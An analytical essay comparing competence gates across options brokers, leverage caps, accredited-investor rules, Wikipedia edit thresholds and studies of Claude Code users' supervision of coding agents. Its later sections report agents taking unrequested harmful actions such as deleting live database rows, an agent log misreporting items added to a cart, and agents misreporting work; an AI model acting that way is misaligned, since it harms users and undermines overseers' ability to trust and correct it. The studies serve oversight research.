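Most of what American brokers know about a customer's competence to trade options usually comes from a form the customer filled in. Tesla had more evidence of its customers' competence, because its cars recorded how owners drove before the company let them use Full Self-Driving.

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. The seller receives a payment, called the premium, and must complete the trade if the buyer uses that right.

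Buyers of options can lose only the premium, but sellers can lose far more. Suppose someone who owns no shares accepts a $200 premium for promising to sell 100 shares at $50 each. If the price rises to $90, they must buy the shares for $9,000 and sell them for $5,000, losing $3,800 after counting the premium.

### Levels and the approval rule

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2360 requires a broker to approve each customer specifically for options trading before accepting an options order. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15*, this applies even to customers who trade without advice. The broker must try to learn essential facts about the customer, including their knowledge, investment experience, age, finances and objectives.

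The rule doesn't require a test. It does call for customers to verify their information, but the broker only shows them their own answers again, which catches typing mistakes but not lies.

Brokers usually sort approved customers into levels. The State of Tennessee's *Ratified Consent Order* describes two levels at Robinhood, a broker that most customers use through a phone app. Level 2 allows basic contracts, and Level 3 adds advanced strategies such as spreads, which combine two or more options. The table gives the most a customer could lose on one contract for 100 shares at $50, before counting the premium.

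| Strategy | Level | What the customer does | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered call | 2 | Owns the shares and sells someone the right to buy them | $5,000 |
| Cash-secured put | 2 | Sets aside $5,000 and sells someone the right to sell them the shares | $5,000 |
| Put spread | 3 | Sells the same put, but also buys the right to sell the shares at $45 | $500 |

The advanced strategy has the smallest maximum loss, as long as both halves of the spread stay in place. Robinhood's levels therefore rank strategies more by how hard they are to understand than by how much a trader can lose. A similar system for AI agents could rank a complicated but harmless data analysis above a one-line command that deletes a database.

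### Robinhood's approval bots

On 30 June 2021, FINRA announced a settlement in which Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood also had to hire an independent consultant. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, which covered system outages and misleading information as well as options approval.

FINRA found that Robinhood had failed to exercise due diligence on options customers since it began offering options in December 2017. Robinhood relied on algorithms, known inside the company as "option account approval bots", with little human oversight. The bots often accepted inconsistent or illogical answers. As a result, Robinhood approved thousands of customers who didn't meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs.

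The settlement also discusses a customer who took his own life in June 2020. In a note, he wrote that he didn't understand how he could have used margin (money borrowed from the broker) when he believed he had not turned it on. FINRA found that Robinhood had shown him and some other customers inaccurate negative cash balances. A stricter approval process would not have corrected those figures. Even skilled supervisors of AI agents have the same problem when an agent misreports its work.

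FINRA's findings don't show how much harm a working gate would have prevented. The restitution went to customers affected by outages and misleading information, not to people whom the bots should have rejected. FINRA also didn't compare those people's losses with those of other options traders. The case is therefore evidence that the broker failed to apply its criteria, but not that the criteria predicted losses.

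### A form that anyone can pass

Robinhood's process had two separate faults, and fixing one would have left the other in place.

One problem was that applicants could fake competence without effort, whereas gaming Tesla's Safety Score took a week of odd driving. A false claim of three years' experience looks the same on a form as a true one, and applicants can easily guess which answers the broker wants.

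Brokers can check applicants' answers for consistency. FINRA's examples in Donachie's *FINRA Firms Should Look Out for Red Flags in Options Trading Applications* include a 21-year-old who claims to have traded options for ten years and an applicant who ticks every investment objective. But these checks catch only careless lies, since a 21-year-old's false claim of two years' experience would be plausible. A broker could learn more from the customer's past trades or from another broker's account statements, though even real experience is only a proxy for competence.

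The other fault was a conflict of interest. Robinhood charged no commission on options trades. Instead, trading firms paid it for sending them customers' orders. These payments for options orders came to about $440 million in 2020, nearly half of Robinhood's revenue, according to its IPO filing. The total penalty for all the charges was less than two months of that income.

A broker in this position gains from every customer it admits and loses nothing when customers lose their own money. It loses money when they can't repay what they borrowed, so it has more reason to check their finances than their knowledge. Replacing the bots with human reviewers would not have changed these incentives.

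An AI company that sold access to autonomous agents would face the same conflict if it also decided who was competent to use them. It would collect subscription or usage fees from the people it admitted, while customers and third parties would bear most of the harm from accidents. A proctored exam would make competence harder to fake, but a company that set its own pass mark could lower it whenever growth slowed. An independent examiner would remove that temptation, and making the company pay for the damage its users cause would reduce it.

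### Enforcement after 2021

On the day of the settlement, Robinhood's *Meeting Our Responsibilities to Customers* (2021) announced hundreds of new support staff and better education about options. These changes may help customers once they are trading, but they don't make the application harder to fake.

FINRA then reviewed how other brokers approve options accounts. Its published update lists questions for firms to consider about how they collect and review customer information, what they disclose, and how they supervise accounts after approval. In 2023, FINRA fined another app-based broker, Webull, $3 million for failing to exercise reasonable diligence before approving options customers. The Tennessee order also covers Robinhood's options and margin approvals, so state regulators have pursued the same failings.

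The rule has been slower to change. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-08* (2022) asked for comments on possible improvements to the rules on options and complex products, and warned about customers who trade without understanding the risks, but it didn't introduce a test. Enforcement so far has mostly pushed brokers to apply their own criteria properly.

FINRA has made a clearer change to its rules on day trading, which means buying and selling the same security within a day. Frequent day traders used to need at least $25,000 in their margin accounts. In April 2026, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) let FINRA replace its day-trading provisions with intraday margin standards. These tie the money a customer must hold to the risk of the positions they take during the day, instead of setting a minimum balance for a class of traders.

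### Leverage caps in Europe

European regulators went further in limiting exposure. A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in an asset's price while the contract is open, so a trader can bet on the price without owning the asset. Brokers offer leverage, which lets customers make bets many times larger than their deposits. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reported that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money on CFDs.

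In August 2018, ESMA capped leverage for retail clients at between 30:1 for major currencies and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. Brokers also had to close a client's positions when the account fell to half the required margin, and clients could no longer lose more than their account held. These limits applied to all retail clients, whatever experience they claimed.

The cap reduces the loss from a given price fall, whether or not the trader understands leverage. A trader with €1,000 and leverage of 200 to 1 controls €200,000, so a fall of half a percent wipes out the deposit. At 30 to 1, the same trader controls €30,000 and the same fall costs €150.

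Australia introduced similar caps in March 2021, and its regulator, ASIC, reported that retail clients' total net losses fell by 91 percent in the first six months. This compares losses before and after the change, so calmer markets or customers leaving for foreign brokers could explain part of the fall. In 2019, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forecast that its permanent version of the European rules would save consumers £267 million to £451 million a year.

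An earlier American cap provides better evidence because researchers had a comparison group. In 2010, US regulators limited retail leverage on major currencies to 50 to 1. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) compared American traders with European ones, whom the rule didn't cover, and estimated that the cap reduced trading volume by 23 percent, highly leveraged traders' losses by 40 percent, and brokers' operating capital by 25 percent. The drop in capital suggests that some brokers had depended on highly leveraged customers.

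This does not mean that traders became more skilled. European brokers must publish the share of their retail accounts that lose money on CFDs, and many still report about three in four, years after the leverage caps took effect. The caps mainly make losses smaller, just as night curfews reduce teenage crashes mainly by limiting when teenagers drive.

Clients can avoid the European caps by asking their broker to treat them as professionals. To qualify, they must meet two of three conditions: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, or at least a year of relevant professional work in finance. Brokers earn more from clients who switch, so they again have a conflict of interest with this group. The first condition also gives clients a reason to trade more. Others can open an account with a broker outside Europe, where the caps don't apply.

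For AI agents, the equivalent of a leverage cap would be a limit on how much damage one unattended run could do. For example, a vendor could cap spending or require a recoverable copy before an agent deletes anything. The vendor could set such a limit without estimating the user's skill, though it would also restrict experts who could safely do without it.

### Wealth as a proxy

American law uses money as a measure of competence more openly in private markets, where companies sell shares without the disclosures required for a public listing. Many of these offerings are open only or mainly to accredited investors. An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000, or $300,000 with a spouse (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*).

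In 2020, the SEC acknowledged that the accredited investor rule had used wealth "as a proxy for financial sophistication" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor). The proxy errs in both directions. A dentist who earns $400,000 and has never read a balance sheet qualifies, while an accounting lecturer who earns $90,000 may not.

Inflation has also loosened the rule without anyone deciding that more people were competent. A 2020 comment letter from PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, cites figures showing that the share of Americans who met the income threshold rose from about 0.5 percent in 1982 to nearly 9 percent by 2020. The SEC had not raised the thresholds during that time.

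But wealth also indicates whether a person can afford to lose the money, which no exam can test. PIABA argues that investors who understand the risks must still be able to withstand the losses. This is a good reason to keep some financial condition, but the current accredited-investor test protects people poorly, since someone with just over $1 million may put all of it into one company. A cap on the share of income or savings that a person can invest would protect them more directly. US crowdfunding rules already set such caps for people who aren't accredited.

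### Qualifying by examination

Since 2020, people with certain professional licences have also counted as accredited investors. This widened access less than it might seem because, according to the Federal Register (2020), candidates for two of the three licences, Series 7 and Series 82, need a connection to a firm in the industry before they can take the exam.

The U.S. Congress' *Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act of 2025* (2025) would let anyone qualify as an accredited investor by passing an exam. The House passed the bill in July 2025, as ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Accredited Investor Bill Calling for FINRA Exam* (2025) reported. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act*, the SEC would have a year to establish the exam and FINRA would run it. The exam would cover types of securities, disclosure requirements and other subjects.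 The proposal also became section 203 of a larger bill, the INVEST Act, as the law firm Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”* describes.

On 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on whether passing an exam developed by FINRA should qualify people. It is also considering credentials such as the licence for certified public accountants. Hunter reports that the exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, take two hours and cost about $100. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it, and a pass would last ten years. The SEC was still accepting comments at the end of November, so nobody can qualify this way yet.

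Supporters argue that the wealth rule keeps ordinary people out of the best investments. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, noted that Amazon went public in 1997 at a valuation of under half a billion dollars, while today's most valuable start-ups stay private much longer. Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, reports his argument and agrees with it. But many young companies fail, so Amazon is a poor guide to what most private investors can expect. Robinhood could also gain business if more of its customers were allowed to buy private investments, though FINRA, not Robinhood, would decide who passed the exam.

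When the SEC raised the idea of a testing route in 2020, the state securities regulators' association, NASAA (2020), called it "deeply flawed" and complained that the SEC was expanding private markets without adding protection for investors. A looser idea from the same consultation would have let anyone invest on a financial professional's recommendation. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) called this "reckless and irresponsible", and noted that the SEC's chairman doubted that the professional's interests would match the investor's.

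Knowledge may also help less in private markets than in public ones. As Hunter explains, private loans rarely trade, so their reported value depends on assumptions and judgment. An investor who passes the exam will know that such values can be wrong, but may lack the information to tell when they are.

The exam would be an alternative to the wealth test, so the dentist would still qualify without taking it. It can therefore make access fairer, but it can't reduce losses among people who already have access. The SEC could learn whether the exam screens for competence by comparing the later losses of people who passed it with those of people who qualified by wealth, as long as both groups invested similar amounts in similar offerings.

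## Wikipedia's trial of restricting new accounts

Wikipedia's software counts what each account has done instead of asking users how experienced they are, as options brokers do. Anyone can open an account without proving who they are, and the account gains editing rights automatically once it is old enough and has made enough edits. An AI company with millions of users it knows nothing about could copy this system at very little cost.

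### Ten edits, then 500

On English Wikipedia, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" when it is four days old and has made ten edits. Its owner can then publish new articles, rename pages, upload files and edit pages that administrators have closed to newcomers. "Extended confirmed" status takes 30 days and 500 edits, and lets the owner edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict. In April 2024, there were about 2.38 million autoconfirmed accounts, most of them inactive, and 70,049 extended-confirmed ones, according to Wikipedia's user access levels page.

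Both thresholds are only rough measures of competence. Users can make the ten edits anywhere on the site, including on their own profile page, and edits to pages that administrators later deleted still count. The numbers have no special authority either. In an early poll recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, 62 percent of votes were for seven days and 20 edits, and 17 percent were for the four days and ten edits that English Wikipedia now uses.

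### The trial

From December 2005, anyone with a Wikipedia account could publish an article immediately, and volunteers had to find and remove the bad ones. In 2011, editors voted by more than two to one to try limiting article creation to autoconfirmed accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, blocked the change until 2017, when it agreed to run an experiment, according to Wikipedia's autoconfirmed article creation trial page.

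The trial, known as ACTRIAL, ran from 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018. Newcomers who tried to create an article landed on a page that suggested other tasks or helped them write a draft. They could submit the draft to Articles for Creation, a queue where experienced editors decide whether to publish it.

Meta-Wiki's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial* lists 22 hypotheses. The researchers expected the rule to discourage people, so that fewer new accounts would make any edits and the encyclopedia would grow more slowly. They also expected more drafts. The rule applied to every new account, leaving no control group, so the researchers compared the first two months with the same months in earlier years and, for many measures, with a forecast based on past trends.

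| Measure | Earlier years | First two months of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts registered per month | 153,600 | 151,000 |
| New accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Drafts submitted for review per day | 53.9 | 137 |

Registrations stayed within the forecast range, and newcomers were as likely to edit as before. Retention rose, but it had already been rising for several years, and Wikipedia's post-trial research report on ACTRIAL leaves open whether the rule contributed. The rule doesn't seem to have motivated people to earn autoconfirmed status. Before the trial, about 10 percent of new accounts that made an edit earned it within 30 days, and that share didn't change noticeably when the status became more valuable.

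Most newcomers never try to write an article, so overall retention might barely change even if the rule drove away many of those who did. According to the report, its findings don't show how Wikipedia loses promising contributors, or whether they would have written about neglected subjects. Newcomers could also still write drafts, so the trial doesn't show what would happen under a restriction that left people with nothing to do but wait.

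The only improvement in articles was that fewer of the worst ones appeared. Deletions fell significantly, mainly because administrators had fewer pages to remove under the fast-track rules for obvious problems. The average quality of articles that passed an automated screen for spam, vandalism and attacks did not change. Autoconfirmed users were not very reliable authors, since 19.4 percent of their articles were later deleted, about the same share as forecast.

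The total number of articles kept growing at about the expected rate, even though earlier statistics suggested that accounts below the threshold had been adding 50 to 100 lasting articles a day. Some of those articles may have arrived later as drafts, or the loss may have been too small to stand out from normal variation.

### The drafts queue

The volunteers who check new articles had less to do, and their backlog shrank considerably from more than 14,000 articles at the start of the trial. But most of the reduction came during a special volunteer effort from mid-December through January, so the rule was only partly responsible.

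Meanwhile, draft reviewers received two and a half times as many submissions as expected. The extra 83 submissions a day would add up to about 15,000 over six months, slightly more than the article backlog at the start. The drafts queue grew faster than in any earlier period the researchers had studied. As with teenage crashes under graduated licensing, measuring harm in only one place would have missed the harm that moved elsewhere.

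A bad draft does less damage than a bad article because few readers see it, but drafts also get less help. An administrator known as Espresso Addict argued that any of hundreds of thousands of editors can fix a flawed article, while a draft's author usually has to fix it alone and often doesn't know how. She had also found reviewers turning down usable drafts for trivial style faults. Her concern is supported by earlier Wikimedia research, summarized in a piece reproduced by infoDOCKET (2014), which found that steering newcomers towards drafts appeared to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they wrote, presumably because of the review backlog.

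The post-trial report found that only about 1.2 percent of pages created as drafts became articles. Later figures are higher but use a different measure. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, compared accepted drafts with deleted ones and found that 8 to 11 percent were accepted each year from 2020 to 2024. Many of the others had gone unedited for six months, after which Wikipedia deletes drafts.

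During a volunteer drive to clear the queue in November 2023, the share of reviews that accepted a draft rose from about 16 to 31 percent. Reviewers explained that they are more willing to take on long or complex drafts during drives, so good drafts had been waiting for someone willing to read them. Any system that sends beginners to human reviewers needs enough reviewers, or it will delay competent people too.

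### Making the rule permanent

The Foundation ended the restriction on 14 March 2018, as planned. In *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, Kudpung (2018) reported that reviewers soon saw a large increase in unsuitable new pages and that the backlog was growing again. If the problem shrank when the restriction began and returned when it ended, that is better evidence of the restriction's effect than a single before-and-after comparison. But the evidence that the problem returned rests on reviewers' impressions, and Kudpung, an administrator, had long argued for the restriction.

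Editors then voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent, and it took effect on 26 April 2018. The researchers' report had eased the main fear, that newcomers would leave, and reviewers wanted a lighter workload. Opponents worried about the drafts queue and about training events, where beginners often write their first article in an afternoon. A second report by Kudpung (2018) quotes a coach at such events in New York who considered the threshold a minor obstacle because experienced helpers could publish the beginners' articles for them.

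Wikipedia now lets event coordinators lift the restriction for people who attend their events, so someone who has met the newcomer can override the count. Two months after the rule became permanent, The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the extra work for draft reviewers was smaller than people feared.

### Gaming the count

Someone who wants extended-confirmed status quickly can add and remove spaces, or run a script that makes hundreds of tiny formatting changes. Many of the people who do this have come back under a new name after administrators blocked them.

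According to Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), about 13 percent of all extended-confirmed accounts end up blocked, compared with more than a third of those that make their 500 edits in the first month. The typical account takes about a year to qualify. Of the accounts that stay unblocked, 2.5 percent qualify at 30 days, compared with 10 percent of those that get blocked.

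Of 1,000 extended-confirmed accounts, about 130 will be blocked. About 13 of those qualified at the earliest possible date, as did about 22 of the 870 that stay in good standing. Qualifying that fast is therefore a strong warning sign, much stronger than failing a driving test was in Ohio. But refusing everyone who did so would stop only a tenth of the accounts that get blocked, and most of the people refused would be innocent. The figures may also exaggerate the link, because editors watch fast accounts more closely and so catch more of them.

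The data came with a proposal to raise the waiting period from 30 days to 90. Its author argued that about 90 percent of honest editors would never notice, while many abusers would have to wait longer and some would lose interest. Nearly everyone who voted opposed the change. Many thought the longer wait would put off keen newcomers but not determined abusers. Others pointed out that after 90 days Wikimedia no longer has the technical data that link one person's accounts, so a longer wait could help abusers hide their past.

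One editor objected that the statistics describe how people behave under the present rule, and that abusers would adapt to a new one. This seems right. Tesla had the same problem once owners knew how it calculated their Safety Score. Raising the number of edits instead would make abusers do more work, but a script can make 1,000 trivial edits almost as easily as 500, and only about two-thirds of the people who reach 500 edits ever reach 1,000.

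Editors who suspect gaming can read an account's whole public history, where long runs of identical small changes are easy to spot. Administrators can then remove the status. In one case in Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log (2025), the user could appeal to get it back after making 500 "substantive" edits outside the Arab–Israeli conflict. The software can't judge whether an edit is substantive, so people have to decide whether the user qualifies the second time. There seems to be no published count of such cases, though one editor who analyses the data called gaming "pretty common".

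Waiting periods are easy to game too. Vandals used to register accounts, leave them idle for four days and then make ten quick edits, which gave them autoconfirmed status within minutes of their first edit. In May 2026, Wikimedia began counting the four days from an account's first edit, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit* describes. Other editors now have several days to notice a vandal before the restrictions lift. The change doesn't apply to extended-confirmed status, and neither rule stops anyone from buying an old account. An administrator in the 2025 discussion quoted an advertisement from a buyer seeking an account with "good factual edit history".

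### Why a weak gate can still pay

A threshold this easy to pass can still be worthwhile, because honest users have to pass it only once, while abusers have to pass it again each time they are caught and blocked. Suppose the trouble of making ten edits and waiting four days is worth $3 to a person. For someone who goes on to write 50 articles, that is 6 cents per article. For a spammer whom administrators block after each article, it is $3 per article, and the spammer will stop if each one earns less than that. Without the blocks, the spammer would also have to pass the threshold only once, so it works only if someone is watching for abuse.

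The ten edits also give reviewers a history to examine. The administrator MER-C said during the 2018 vote that the rule made paid spam stand out enough for simple behaviour checks to detect it. A new account that makes ten tiny changes and then publishes a glowing article about a small company is more suspicious than one that publishes the same article with no earlier edits.

AI may be reducing this advantage by letting people make plausible edits with almost no effort. The Signpost (2025) reported that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, though editors may also have become better at recognising them. Draft submissions rose about 23 percent in 2025, but reviewers accepted about the same share as before, so the extra drafts weren't obviously worse.

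A Wikipedia guideline from March 2026 bars all editors, including experienced ones, from putting text generated by a language model into articles, with narrow exceptions such as help with polishing their own writing (Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

### When mistakes can't be undone

Wikipedia can keep its restrictions on new accounts weak mainly because mistakes on the site are easy to fix. Anyone can reverse a bad edit in seconds, and an administrator can delete a bad article or restore one deleted in error. These fixes don't undo all the harm, since a reader may already have believed a false claim and volunteers spend hours cleaning up.

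The cost of letting the wrong people through a gate depends on how much damage each of them does. If 130 of the 1,000 people who pass should not have, and each causes damage that costs $5 to clean up, the total is $650. If each of them wiped a $5,000 database, the total would be $650,000. The gate is equally accurate in both cases, but it is good enough only in the first.

Some of an AI agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, but a deleted database or a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. A vendor could reasonably use a short history of supervised sessions to decide who may let an agent edit recoverable files unattended, but that history would be a poor reason to let the agent send money.

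Even for recoverable work, Wikipedia is an imperfect comparison because its edits are public, so strangers can find and fix mistakes. An agent's mistakes usually happen on a private computer, where the novice who caused them may be the only person who could notice them. Wikipedia's thresholds also mostly deter careless or dishonest people, whereas most newcomers to AI agents want the work to go well. Ten sessions, like ten edits, would show that someone had used the tool, but not that they could tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

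People, rather than automatic counts, decide who gets Wikipedia's most dangerous permissions. Interface administrators can change code that runs in other people's browsers, so they must use two-factor authentication and already be administrators, whom the community appoints after a detailed discussion of their record. There were nine in April 2024. The 54 people who could look up users' IP addresses, which nobody can make private again after a leak, had to pass a similar discussion, win the approval of an elected committee and sign a confidentiality agreement.

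## Claude Code: what user expertise predicts about agent use

A Claude Code transcript records what the user asked for, checked and corrected. Anthropic can therefore learn more about Claude Code users than Wikipedia can learn about newcomers by automatically counting their edits, which doesn't measure the edits' quality. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and compares how sessions ended for users with different levels of expertise.

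### Expertise at the task

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

Each rating applies to one task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

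The model also classified how each session ended. A "verified success" means the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed work or the user's confirmation. Experts may choose different work from novices, so Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, subject, month and estimated value, and accounted for whether the user had a software job.

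| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Trouble here means an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices', so novices may get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. If so, the table probably understates how much expertise helps with a given problem.

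Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a gate with one low threshold would capture most of what these ratings can predict.

A person's occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30 percent of sessions and everyone else in 26 percent. In sessions that produced code, the two groups had almost the same rate of partial success, at 89 and 88 percent. Requiring a programming job for access would therefore shut out many people who do nearly as well as programmers.

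### What barring novices would cost

If 77 percent of novice sessions at least partly succeed, barring 1,000 of them would prevent about 230 outright failures and about 770 full or partial successes. Barring 1,000 sessions by more expert users would prevent only 80 to 90 failures.

Sessions with users rated as novices therefore have 2.7 times the failure rate, whereas drivers in Ohio who had failed one driving test had only 8 percent more crashes. But even with this much stronger predictor, more than three quarters of the sessions barred would have been of some use. Barring novices would do more good than harm only if the average failure did more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average useful session does good.

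In most failures, the user probably loses only some time and part of a subscription, and is usually the best judge of whether the attempt is worth it. A stronger case for restricting novices has to be based on harm to other people.

Novices who could still use the agent while approving its actions would lose less than this, but might gain less. The study provides no evidence that approving each command would turn a novice's failed session into a successful one.

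### Failure and harm

Anthropic did not measure harm to others in this study, and failure is a poor substitute for it. When a novice gives up before the agent has written any code, the session has failed but probably harmed no one. A session can also succeed and cause harm, for example if the agent puts a customer list on a public web page at the user's request.

Experts may expose other people to more risk. A typical expert prompt leads to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice prompt. If every action carried the same small chance of an accident, the expert's prompt would be more than twice as likely to cause one. Experts may well choose safer actions, but the success rates don't measure that.

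Other data measure harm more directly but don't measure users' skill. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4 percent. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

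*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses coding-agent sessions from real users. It found that "vibe-coded" commits, in which people leave the writing to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. This is some evidence for limiting how much an agent does without human involvement, but it doesn't show whether a skilled person can leave the writing to an agent more safely than a novice can.

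Anthropic could test whether user expertise predicts harm by agents, since it has one model that rates expertise and another that grades harm. It could rate users on their earlier sessions, then compare how often agents deleted data or leaked credentials in their later ones.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at experience instead of expertise. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions.

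Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) supports this reading. It combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 people, all with at least three years' experience. These developers planned the work, supervised the agent actively and gave it only a few tasks at a time, though they didn't always read the code.

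The same figures also fit growing complacency. Users may stop checking because nothing has gone wrong so far, much as drivers in partly automated cars became less attentive over a month. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems.

Interruptions rise partly because someone asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone on full auto-approve has to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that breakdown holds for experienced users, they interrupt with context or a correction in only about 3 percent of turns.

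Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt, so interruptions per turn could rise even as people oversee each action less closely. For example, five interruptions per 100 turns of five actions each is one per 100 actions, while nine interruptions per 100 turns of 12 actions each is 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because the action counts come from the June study and describe novices and experts, not new and experienced users.

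Experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five or more a day. People who distrusted the agent may have left long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action.

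A third possibility is that users who stop approving actions lose little oversight. According to Anthropic, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and most of its paid testers approved even a plainly dangerous command. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People seem to think harder about what the agent should do than about each command it runs.

To tell better supervision from complacency, researchers would need to know whether users interrupt when the agent is making a mistake. Suppose the agent makes three serious mistakes in 100 turns, and two users each interrupt nine of those turns. A user who interrupts at random will stop an average of about 0.3 mistakes, while a good supervisor with the same interruption rate might stop all three. A vendor could plant harmless mistakes, or use later bug fixes to identify real ones, and follow the same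 people from their first session onwards.

### Do skilled people catch an agent's mistakes?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in Singapore complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They planted mistakes in two tasks, so that the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

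Beginners fixed 17 percent of these hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the beginners had fixed one more defect, their rate would have risen from 17 to 25 percent, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

People who often gave AI agents multistep tasks did not catch detectably more defects than people who rarely did. If this holds in larger groups, a gate based on the number of sessions would not identify the users who are better at catching defects.

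Dissanayake and colleagues analysed 71 attempts involving hidden defects, and in 65 of them the participant went beyond the required checks. But 23 of those 65 efforts were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant. To catch the billing error, a participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

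A competence test for people who supervise agents could use tasks like these, which resemble the real job more closely than a quiz does. Examiners would have to choose the defects carefully. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task but only 8 percent in the hardest one, so the same person could pass one version of the test and fail another.

Practice with feedback may help users fix hidden defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They may have learned to check better, or they may have realised that the study contained traps. One participant reported suspecting a trap after failing a task and checking more thoroughly as a result.

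Even so, if only advanced programmers could hand off an agent's work unreviewed, 43 percent of such defects would get through at these rates. That is much lower than the 83 percent for beginners, but critical code would still need another check.

These defects also reveal a weakness in Anthropic's success rates. Passing tests can count as hard evidence of success, but the tests that participants had to run caught none of these defects, so a model reading the transcript could easily record a verified success. Programming skill may therefore matter more than the small gap between occupations suggests, because programmers may catch errors that the measure misses.

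Familiarity with agents did little to help people catch errors in another setting. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm, all of whom knew how such agents work, to supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Ten of the 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

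In a later study, a redesigned display helped 12 people find errors faster, but it did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Better tools for supervisors may therefore save time without removing the need for a competence gate.

Experience with a project seems to affect how people review an agent's work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analyses 6,819 accepted code changes made by agents. Core developers, the more experienced group, reviewed the changes more deeply, while peripheral developers tended to accept them even when verification was incomplete. A project could block all changes until the checks have finished, which would solve much of this problem without assessing anyone's competence.

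### Judging one's own skill

If a vendor asks users how competent they are, as options brokers do, instead of testing them, users will often answer inaccurately even when they have no reason to lie. When participants in the Singapore experiment missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating form and a multiple-choice test on the same broad subjects. Correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in scores. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low, and another 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

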